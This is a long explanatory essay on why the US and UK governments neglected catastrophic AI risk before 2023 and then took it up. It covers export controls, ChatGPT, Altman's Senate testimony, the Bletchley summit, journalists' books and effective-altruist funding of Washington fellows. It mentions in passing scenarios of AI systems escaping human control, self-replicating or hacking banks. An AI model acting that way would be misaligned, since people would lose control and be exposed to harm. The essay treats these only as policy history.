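# Competing accounts of why governments neglected AI risk and why they turned to it in 2023

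## What governments did about advanced AI before and during 2023

During 2023 several governments, chiefly the United States and the United Kingdom, began to treat catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence as a policy issue. Until then, most had approached AI as a question of economic competitiveness, ethics or military advantage. By November the British prime minister had discussed "existential threats" with the heads of AI companies, the US president had ordered developers to report on their largest models, and 28 countries had signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm. Journalists, scholars, former officials and campaigners disagree about why this changed and who deserves the credit or blame. Some dispute that governments had neglected the subject before 2023.

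Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or future. Frontier AI, a term that entered official use in 2023, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting at Bletchley Park that November, defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. The government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the same summit, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, though those versions are now far behind the frontier.

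Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, often counted in arithmetic operations. The UK government estimated that the compute developers used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade. Officials can measure compute and restrict the chips that supply it, so it comes up repeatedly in the events of 2022 and 2023.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. Some of its donors made AI risk a funding priority years before ChatGPT, which is why many explanations of governments' turn to AI risk in 2023 include the movement.

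### How governments framed AI before 2023

President Donald Trump set out the American position in February 2019 in an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He told federal agencies to promote AI research, train workers, develop technical standards, protect civil liberties and keep critical AI technology away from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The order mentions safety in connection with testing and deploying products and releasing government data, but contains nothing about AI systems escaping human control.

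The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was similar in spirit. It aimed to make Britain a "global AI superpower" with the most pro-innovation regulation in the world. But near the end it also said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with broad human-level abilities whose goals diverge from those of the people it is supposed to serve. The government promised to assess long-term AI risks across its departments, and to work with defense officials and leading researchers on preventing catastrophic ones. This was an early but modest exception to governments' neglect of AI risk. The strategy listed the promise about catastrophic risks last among ten governance actions and scheduled it for the next twelve months "and beyond".

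American officials had also considered the extreme scenarios and decided against acting on them. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the Obama White House's National Science and Technology Council, describes an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines and humans lose control of their destiny or go extinct. The Council concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with the private-sector experts who thought general AI was at least decades away. It also argued that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified: address existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on longer-term ones.

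That second argument was reasonable in 2016, when nobody had a concrete proposal that made sense only if the fears were justified. By 2023 people were asking governments to halt the training of the largest models, so the right policy now depended on whether the fears were justified.

### October 2022 to November 2023

On October 7, 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said China used such chips for weapons of mass destruction, autonomous military systems, military planning and human rights abuses. One official added that China sought to lead the world in AI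 by 2030. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that, at a briefing six days later, the Bureau linked the rules to National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's September goal of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. None of these stated reasons concerns a danger from AI itself, whatever former officials have since said about their thinking.

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 as a free "research preview" and listed its shortcomings, which included plausible wrong answers, wordiness and occasional compliance with harmful requests. HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) reports that a million people used it within five days and that analysts at the bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023. According to OpenAI's announcement, ChatGPT came from a series of models that had finished training in early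 2022. This matters for the argument about causes because the underlying capability had existed for most of a year before the public, and most politicians, noticed it.

The next push came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's new GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. The letter asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", alongside questions about propaganda and lost jobs. It also proposed that governments create new regulators, track large pools of compute, require audits, establish liability for harm and fund safety research. More than 31,000 people have signed. No laboratory or government adopted the pause,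 and a week after the letter's date the British government published a white paper on AI regulation that kept to its pro-innovation approach of 2021.

May was the busiest month of 2023. Early that month, the White House called in technology chief executives, and federal agencies promised to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer protection laws. On May 16, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He proposed a US or global agency to regulate the most powerful systems (The Christian Science Monitor, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, 2023). He also supported licensing requirements, according to researchers at CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on security policy. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules.

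The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), is a useful check on later claims that the hearing was about extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened with a clone of his own voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. He then listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud, and said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. Senator Josh Hawley came closer to discussing catastrophe when he asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Blumenthal also had a motive that had little to do with the technology, since he said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and he did not want to repeat the mistake.

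Eight days later, on May 24, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The companies agreed to work with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. The trade publication Silicon UK, in *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*, called this the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged such a threat. British officials had expressed a similar concern in writing twenty months earlier.

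On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement, which HISTORY.com's editors quote in part: "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signers included prominent AI scientists and the three company heads who had met Sunak six days earlier. Downing Street had already changed its language by then, so the published statement cannot have been the reason, although private versions of the argument could have reached Sunak sooner.

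On July 21 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for security risks before release and to guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. On October 30 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to require developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. Those requirements were the part of the order aimed at frontier AI. Much of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy, consumers and work. How it was drafted is in dispute.

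Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The UK government kept its scope narrow, focusing on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing national and international processes, but denied that it meant to minimize them. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognizing that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute on the first day, and on the second Sunak launched a British one, which grew out of the Taskforce.

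### What an explanation of 2023 has to contain

A typical short explanation might be that governments ignored the danger until ChatGPT alarmed the public, and that AI companies then steered ministers toward rules that suited them. This explanation contains five separate claims, and the evidence for one does little to support the others.

The baseline claim is that governments ignored the danger of advanced AI. This is false if it means that officials never considered catastrophic risk, since the 2016 White House report and the 2021 British strategy both discussed it. The claim is much better supported if it means that governments devoted few powers and little money to the subject. The firmest British commitments in 2021, for example, were to monitor, assess and consult.

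The turning point in this account is the release of ChatGPT. The choice of date has a large but easily missed effect on the explanation. An account that starts with the chip controls of October 2022 will probably focus on China, while one that starts with three chief executives' visit to Downing Street on May 24, 2023 will almost inevitably focus on corporate access.

The sentence also names a cause (public alarm) and a responsible actor (the companies), and it could be right about one and wrong about the other. Public alarm might explain why a prime minister had to do something about AI without explaining who persuaded him to hold a summit on frontier models.

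The last part is an implied counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without the supposed cause. In this example, the claim is that ministers left to themselves would have written different rules, presumably stricter ones or ones about other harms. Writers seldom state this claim, and it is the hardest part to test. The best available checks are comparisons with governments that lacked the supposed cause and evidence of what officials had planned before it arrived.

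### Five causes and what each would lead us to expect

The most commonly named causes are ChatGPT, company lobbying, networks linked to effective altruism, geopolitical positioning, and particular leaders and their advisers. More than one could be right. For instance, ChatGPT could explain why politicians took an interest in AI at all in 2023, while something else explains why some of them paid attention to loss of control. Blumenthal's regret over social media doesn't fit any of the five very well, so the list may be incomplete. Still, each cause should have left different evidence if it was the main one.

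If ChatGPT was a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws attention to a problem, official interest should be thin before November 2022, rise in many countries at about the same time, and follow what ordinary users could see a chatbot do. The Senate hearing fits this account well. Hawley told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet reached the public, and Blumenthal's worries were mostly about fakes, fraud and jobs. The chip controls fit badly because they came before ChatGPT. There is also no obvious path from a chatbot that sometimes gives plausible but wrong answers to a summit on loss of control.

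If company lobbying shaped policy, we should find meetings shortly before decisions, company proposals in official texts, and rules that large firms can bear more easily than their rivals. Critics call the last of these regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation to its advantage. Some of this evidence exists. Altman asked for licensing, the July commitments were voluntary, and the UK government acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI built on ones from "civil society and corporate actors". But a chief executive who sincerely feared his own product might also ask for a regulator. Evidence of what companies opposed in private would distinguish sincere fear from self-interest better than their public requests do. Congress passed no licensing law, so if that was the aim, the lobbying failed.

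If EA-linked networks mattered most, their ideas should appear in research and advocacy well before officials adopted them, and people funded by the movement's donors should have been close to the drafting of policy. The ideas did appear early. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that the step from human-level to superhuman AI could be rapid and that a superintelligent system would by default be indifferent to human well-being. At about the same time, the White House was concluding that such concerns should have little effect on policy. But their early appearance shows only that the ideas were available. Showing that the networks mattered most would require evidence of who was involved, what jobs they held and which drafts they worked on. The claim also implies that without the networks, governments would have responded to ChatGPT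 with little beyond measures on misinformation, bias and employment.

If geopolitical positioning drove governments to act on AI, we would expect them to have acted before ChatGPT, to have focused on chips and rivals more than the behavior of models, and to have timed their announcements against one another. The October 2022 chip controls are the best evidence for this explanation. The joint statement from Downing Street, in which the UK government described Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion", also suggests ambition for national standing, and Biden signed his order two days before Sunak's summit opened. China's signature at Bletchley is harder to explain this way. Writers who cite geopolitics may mean rivalry with China or competition among allies for the leading role, which are different motives.

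If individuals explain the turn to AI risk, policy should change when a particular person arrives, changes their mind or hires a new adviser, and similar governments without that person should behave differently. Britain is the natural place to look, because its government's public language changed markedly between the white paper of late March and the joint statement of May 24, under the same prime minister and the same party. A change of office cannot explain that shift, but a change in what Sunak believed or whom he listened to could, as could two months of public alarm. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testimony about private conversations, and most of the people able to give it took part in the decisions.

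## Journalists' and insiders' books about OpenAI and DeepMind

Five writers on the leading AI companies have also tried to explain, mostly in passing, why officials ignored AI risk or came to worry about it. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a critical history of OpenAI, and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) is a biography of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) follows the rivalry between Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a portrait of Hassabis. *The Coming Wave* (2023) is by Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and later became estranged from him.

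All five books describe government from the companies' point of view. They are therefore good evidence about which executives reached which politicians, but much weaker evidence about what the politicians would have done without those executives.

### Whom the authors talked to

Hao conducted about 300 interviews with some 260 people, according to *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), a podcast conversation with her. Ninety of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and another 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the data company Scale AI. Altman would not speak to her. Hao spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019, she said in Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), and her profile of the company the next year displeased its leaders so much that they refused to talk to her for three years. But she said many employees liked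 the profile and wanted to talk to her because of it. Her sources therefore probably overrepresent people who already distrusted OpenAI's leadership.

Hagey had the access that Hao lacked. W. W. Norton's page for *The Optimist* quotes a review by Tim Wu, a law professor and former White House official, who says the book is critical even though Altman cooperated with it. The book draws on more than 250 interviews, according to PrometheusRoot's entry on a site about AI books.

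Mallaby talked with Hassabis for over thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank that employs him (*Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*). He also talked to more than a hundred people in and around DeepMind, including Suleyman, as Deepanshu Mohan and Aman Chain report in their review for The Wire, an Indian news site. Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, interviewed former employees of both laboratories and the principal of Altman's old school. Suleyman wrote as a participant. When his book came out, he was running Inflection, one of the seven companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House that July.

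### Altman's testimony as the books tell it

The night before his Senate testimony on May 16, 2023, Altman had dinner with dozens of members of Congress. Fortune reported that several of them told CNBC they were impressed by his comments. The senators who questioned him the next day were far friendlier than they and their colleagues had been to the heads of Meta and TikTok. According to a news story carried by TechYes, they occasionally thanked him for his testimony, and Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be interested in working at an agency Congress might create to regulate AI. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, thought the mood showed how effective private events like the dinner had been.

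In Hendrix's *The Race for AI Supremacy* (2024), another podcast interview, Olson recalled Kennedy's question as an offer to make Altman the regulator, and took it as a sign of lawmakers' "strange level of dependency" on Silicon Valley. She said they depend on technology companies because the companies can afford many lobbyists and their products have become something like public utilities. She thinks Altman habitually moves toward authority and controversy to protect himself from later trouble.

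She doesn't think he was scheming. In her telling, Altman and Hassabis both began with idealistic aims and tried to keep AI out of the control of a single corporation. DeepMind spent years trying to break away from Google and become a "global interest corporation" under a board of eminent outsiders, and it approached people like Barack Obama and Al Gore. Google refused to let it go. Both men needed enormous sums to build AI, and the companies with the money wanted profit and growth.

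This is a plausible account of what happened to the laboratories, but it explains less about Washington. Lawmakers already depended on Silicon Valley in 2021, so their dependence can explain why they deferred to Altman once they had taken up AI risk, but not why they took it up in 2023.

Hao makes the bolder claim that Altman changed the subject. She told Democracy Now! that when senators asked about jobs, environmental impact and copyright, he replied that the thing to worry about was rogue AI systems escaping from data centers. This had not happened yet, so regulation would fall on models that did not exist. She said all the senators then turned their attention from current to future regulation.

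Her version of Altman's words is a harsh paraphrase. HYGO News' *Samuel Altman, CEO, OpenAI (ChatGPT) on AI regulations, Senate Hearing* transcribes the exchange in which Kennedy gave Altman his "shot". Altman did aim licensing at the most powerful systems, proposing an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also proposed tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could replicate itself and escape into the wild. But he presented the tests as a response to a hypothesis that Kennedy had just put forward, so at least one senator did not need Altman to steer him toward the subject.

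Senator Blumenthal's opening remarks about jobs, fraud and fakes can't show whether Altman redirected the senators' attention, because Blumenthal made them before Altman spoke. The senators' later actions are a better test, and Congress passed no broad law on either current or future harms. The redirection Hao describes would have made a difference only if Congress had been on its way to regulating copyright or labor before Altman arrived. Its failure to regulate social media, which Blumenthal regretted at the hearing, suggests that it was not.

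Her argument is stronger as a claim about whose concerns policymakers heard. According to a reader's chapter-by-chapter summary of *Empire of AI*, Hollywood concept artists traveled to Washington to explain how image generators threatened their work, but lost their meetings on the day Altman testified.

Altman's approach to Washington in 2023 seems to have been an old habit. In the late 2000s he ran Loopt, a company whose app let friends see each other's locations. According to a reader's summary of Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, he went to Washington to help shape the rules on location sharing before regulators came to him. He also accepted limits on the product, including a ban on users under fourteen and repeated reminders to users that they were sharing their location. Loopt posed no risk of mass death, so neither a sudden fear of extinction nor a plan specific to AI is needed to explain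 why Altman courted senators in 2023. His cooperation wasn't only for show, since the limits narrowed Loopt's product. But his character doesn't explain why Congress gave him so much more attention in 2023 than it had when he ran Loopt.

### Money and belief in "Gods and Demons"

Hao's tenth chapter, *Gods and Demons*, describes a cause that predates ChatGPT. She argues that effective altruism supplied the money, many of the recruits and much of the vocabulary behind the fear of rogue AI.

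Hao begins with the movement's use of expected value, which weights how good or bad each possible outcome of an action would be by its probability. Her example is a 2013 paper by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, that compared working for a charity with getting rich and donating. The rich graduate might pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one where the graduate would have worked. Half of the good the graduate could have done as a charity worker would have happened anyway, which doubles the donor's advantage. On these assumptions, the donor does forty times as much good (2 × 10 × 2). Hao calls the numbers arbitrary.

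The same arithmetic makes extinction a priority even when it is unlikely, because the loss includes everything that future generations would have had. By 2018 MacAskill was naming three main causes: global health, factory farming and existential risks (pandemics, nuclear war and rogue AI). Hao writes that such risks count "no matter how improbable", which describes the formula fairly but is misleading about the movement's members. Her own glossary of their slang includes "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI catastrophe, and someone who puts it at one in five has reason to worry even without counting future generations.

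Hao then traces where the funding came from. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership formed in 2011 between GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky ran, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, a cofounder of Anthropic. At the start of 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried announced the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion by the end of the year. Largely because of these two donors, funding for EA-backed AI safety research exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Hao's figures come from Open Philanthropy's data and estimates compiled by a member of the EA community.

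A hundred million dollars a year was a lot for a small research field but very little for the industry, since Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The timing matters more than the amount, because the surge came before ChatGPT. Hao connects it with the leap in ability from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3 and with the pandemic, which made a movement that had warned about pandemics look prescient. According to the summary of Hagey's book, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel, who funded Yudkowsky's institute, had built a network of people worried about superintelligence, with its own donors and conferences, years before OpenAI existed.

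FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud, and many people in the technology industry stopped calling themselves effective altruists. Even so, within a year a British prime minister was hosting a summit on AI risk, one of the movement's concerns. Hao argues that people gave up the label but kept nearly everything else, including the movement's social networks, values and jargon, and that existential risk from AI kept the prominence the movement had won for it.

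That is believable, because a person who disowns a movement still has the same friends, job and opinions. But most of the people Hao describes in this chapter went to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, where the movement's online forums had encouraged them to work. She doesn't show them working in a ministry or a Senate office. The clearest political effort in the chapter, Bankman-Fried's, had little success. He gave tens of millions of dollars to candidates of both parties, and the first EA-backed candidate for Congress lost a primary in Oregon. Grants that placed fellows in Washington are a more plausible link between the movement and government.

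The chapter ends with Hao's most quoted idea, that the two sides in Silicon Valley's quarrel over AI, known as Doomers and Boomers, were "preaching from the same bible". The Boomers' movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), started largely as a joke at EA's expense and grew into a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. In Hao's view, each side treated artificial general intelligence (AGI) as almost inevitable, focused on the long term, and claimed the moral authority to keep AI under its own control. Olson heard much the same from a former effective altruist with a Southern Baptist upbringing, who called AGI "rapture for nerds".

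Hao is right that the camps agreed on something most people in 2022 would have found bizarre. Her point about control is less convincing. Mallaby told the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, in Goldsmith's *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, that the investor Marc Andreessen wants to back start-ups that will probably use open-weight models, whose learned numbers anyone can download. That is nearly the opposite of keeping the technology within a small group. The camps' common faith also explains little about policy, since one camp wanted limits on AI development and the other wanted none.

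Calling a belief religious also leaves open whether it is true. In 2025 Hao told Democracy Now! that no scientific evidence showed AGI could be built and that those who expected it soon were relying purely on belief. A year later Mallaby described how the Trump administration, which had not wanted to discuss regulation, reversed itself "on a dime" in response to an existing system, Anthropic's Mythos, which was good enough at hacking to threaten banks.

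### Private warnings and pessimism aversion

Mallaby told Goldsmith that after ChatGPT came out, Hassabis suggested to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an international discussion of AI safety that would include China. Hassabis never mentioned this in the many hours he spent with Mallaby, his biographer, who heard it from other people, including Sunak's advisers. The story therefore doesn't depend on Hassabis boasting, but advisers can misremember where an idea came from, and Sunak may have heard the same suggestion from others. According to Mohan and Chain, Mallaby places the resulting summit at Bletchley Park in a series of failed attempts to govern AI, along with OpenAI's nonprofit board.

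Mallaby also disputes the common picture of companies fighting off regulators. Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, has said on the record that the laboratories did not resist the idea of regulation and urged him to act. Few of them objected to the US AI Safety Institute either. Mallaby concedes that the rules of the time barely constrained anyone. This weakens the evidence, because a company gives up little by welcoming such rules.

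Mallaby argues that officials had two kinds of dangerous user in mind, a distinction missing from the company-centered story. One was China, which the chip controls of October 2022 addressed, and the other was a mixed group of terrorists, criminals and rogue states. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* claims that concern about the arrival of AGI was also part of the motive for the controls, though the Commerce Department gave no such reason when it announced them. If Transformer is right, some officials had been thinking about very powerful AI for a year or two before Altman's dinner with Congress.

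Mohan and Chain complain that Mallaby's admiration for Hassabis sometimes becomes advocacy, and that he treats Suleyman's disputed departure from DeepMind as settled. They also find little in the book about the labor behind AI systems, the writers and artists whose work trained them, or the Global South. Hao covers these subjects at length. The more attention an account gives them, the easier it is to see the focus on catastrophic risk in 2023 as a diversion rather than as overdue good sense.

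In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman attributes the earlier neglect to "pessimism aversion", a tendency to turn away from conclusions that seem too dark. Some such reluctance surely exists, but governments plan for nuclear war and pandemics, which are just as dark, so it doesn't explain why they neglected AI in particular. In 2016 the White House's science council openly discussed human extinction and gave reasons for setting it aside. Those reasons could be called a cover for discomfort, but so could any reason for doing nothing. A permanent human tendency also can't explain a change that took place within a few months of 2023.

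Mallaby and Olson attribute part of the neglect to DeepMind keeping its worries quiet. From 2016 to 2019, Hassabis ran a secret campaign, Project Mario, to make Google accept an independent board to oversee safety. When Mallaby learned of it through leaks, DeepMind's general counsel tried to tell him he could not publish it. Officials had public warnings about AI from philosophers and nonprofits, but they did not know that the head of a leading laboratory was worried enough to fight its parent company over safety oversight.

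### Regulatory capture, step by step

Hao and Olson both come close to alleging regulatory capture in their accounts of the hearing. The economist George Stigler, who gave the theory its classic form in 1971, argued that established firms often want regulation because the state can keep rivals out, which firms can't easily do themselves. To apply this to AI, a critic has to show who gains, what rule would bring the gain, and how the firms obtained that rule.

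Licensing would probably benefit companies that sell access to the most capable proprietary models and hurt smaller developers, companies that publish open-weight models, and the investors behind them. On the day of the hearing, a columnist in Fortune (2023) predicted that Anthropic, Microsoft and Google would follow OpenAI in advocating some kind of licensing.

A license produces this result because much of its cost is fixed. Suppose that testing, security and lawyers cost $20 million a year. A company with $2 billion in revenue would spend one percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $10 million couldn't pay for them at all. Gizmodo similarly explained that a company might ask Congress for regulation because rules that make it too expensive to enter a market help the firms already there. By the end of May 2023 the business press in general had taken up the suspicion, including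 The Economist in *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023).

The best evidence of how the industry exerted influence concerns access and expertise, as seen in the dinner and the deference at the hearing. West argued that executives also encouraged the belief that AI is too difficult for Congress to grasp, which shifts responsibility from elected officials to the industry. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) recommended safety standards, more visibility for regulators and possibly licenses for deploying or even developing frontier models. Its writers included people with ties to OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to the summary of Hao's book. Lobbying money seems to have mattered less at this stage. The New Republic's *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support* reports that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying the federal government in 2024, up from the year before.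 That is a modest sum for a company of its size, and most of the growth came after the events discussed here.

So critics can make a reasonable case about who would gain from a license and how, but no license was ever introduced. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman had expected Congress to establish a "basic framework" after his testimony, but it never did. He attributed the inaction to the speed of the technology and the difficulty of regulating the right things without slowing innovation.

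This failure doesn't undermine Hao's version of the charge, because in her account the companies gained an absence of rules on copyright, jobs and the environment, which benefits every AI company, including the small ones. But Congress fails to act so often that its inaction is weak evidence of anyone's influence, and Europe fits her account poorly. Altman also toured European capitals, and Olson says that leaders there and in Washington responded very warmly, yet the European Union still adopted an AI Act that covers bias and fairness. The EU had proposed the act in 2021, so European officials, unlike American senators, already had a draft to defend when Altman arrived.

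Goldsmith suggested a simpler motive to Mallaby. If something goes wrong, a company can say that it asked for regulation and the government did nothing. This is close to Olson's idea of inoculation, and it would make sense even if Congress never passed a licensing law that kept out rivals. Mallaby agreed that Altman was probably insincere, but thought that the heads of the laboratories differed and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was the most likely to choose safety under pressure.

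### When a company wants a sound rule

A request for regulation can be self-interested and still propose a good rule. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that government involvement is needed because voluntary measures would probably not make developers comply with safety standards. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on who employs the people making it. A later essay with the same main title, by Anderljung and Korinek (2024), also calls for strong oversight and transparent reporting for the most advanced systems.

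A rule's design also affects whom it burdens. Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. Such a law would place no obligations on a small start-up, so it would be unlikely to keep start-ups out of the market. Altman's proposed license was also meant for work above a certain scale. Firms just below a threshold have the most to fear from it, along with open-weight developers, who can't withdraw a model once they have released it.

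A contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* defends including the companies in policy discussions, arguing that excluding the people who build AI leads to "ignorant policy". That is a good reason to consult them, but not to do so over a private dinner. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, shows that one can distrust Altman and still take his warning about AI seriously. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus cites Hao's and Hagey's reporting as further evidence that Altman can't be trusted. He then asks why the government still has so much faith in Altman, given Altman's own warning that AI could do significant harm to the world.

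By May 2025 Altman had changed his position. When he testified before the Senate again, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, accused him of "opposing all meaningful regulation". Hao pointed out that Altman also warned against fifty different sets of state rules, and that the House soon passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. She said the timing was no coincidence, but admitted that she had not reported on how the ban got into the bill. The Senate later removed the ban.

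Altman's reversal is hard to reconcile with the licensing version of capture. If a federal license would have protected OpenAI from competitors in 2023, it should have been at least as attractive in 2025, when OpenAI had more of them. The reversal fits better with Goldsmith's suspicion that Altman never expected to get what he asked for, and with Hao's view that he tells each audience what it wants to hear. Mallaby offers a kinder explanation, that Altman may once have meant it but the race then overwhelmed whatever willingness he had to slow down.

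## News investigations of philanthropic money in Washington

Karen Hao traced effective altruism's money mainly into the AI laboratories. Brendan Bordelon (2023) described a route by which the movement could also have influenced government policy. His Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported in the autumn of 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, took the name Coefficient Giving (2025) two years later.

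### Who worked where

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to develop AI legislation. Each of the three had a fellow from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that grew out of an Open Philanthropy program. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the May hearing. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other Horizon fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

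These placements are well established because Horizon listed its fellows on its website and several offices discussed theirs when Bordelon asked. But the offices' answers make the network look a little smaller. Young's fellow was a biosecurity specialist, and the senator's spokesperson said the fellow had limited involvement in AI policy. The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that supports chipmaking and research.

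Much larger sums went to think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. It had already given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also had ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy program officer sat on Anthropic's board.

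Bordelon's most specific evidence of an attempt to change the law came from RAND. On April 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior researcher there, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations. Alstott wrote that about 40 congressional staffers of both parties had already received it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said this was because the document wasn't final. Some congressional staff had therefore heard the idea before Altman proposed licensing to the Senate four weeks later. But Alstott was not a fellow, and the email doesn't show what the 40 staffers did with the proposal.

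### How the Horizon fellowship works

The program began inside Open Philanthropy, which reported spending $2,869,940 on the 2022 class. The 15 fellows it supported started work that summer, some months before ChatGPT came out. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had helped launch CSET, ran the program and then turned it into Horizon.

Horizon pays the fellows' salaries under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which allows nonprofits to pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings. About two-fifths came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Some of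 the rest came through funds that pass on other people's donations, which makes the couple's full share hard to calculate.

After roughly ten weeks of part-time training, fellows decide which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them, and the offices interview them and make offers. The host organization then fully supervises and directs their work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for the 2027 class. Heinrich's spokesperson likewise told Bordelon that Heinrich's fellow always worked under senior aides.

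Fellows may work on whatever they and their hosts agree on. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that one had helped run a federal program for free COVID tests and masks, and that others had studied how to audit AI tools for equity. But Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the page for applicants to the second class, listed drafting legislation and educating members of Congress among the likely duties. Fellows are not barred under these terms from working on subjects their funder cares about. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks they should be, and calls the present arrangement a conflict of interest. Zwetsloot said that, as a safeguard, Horizon refuses money from any donor who seems to want specific policy outcomes.

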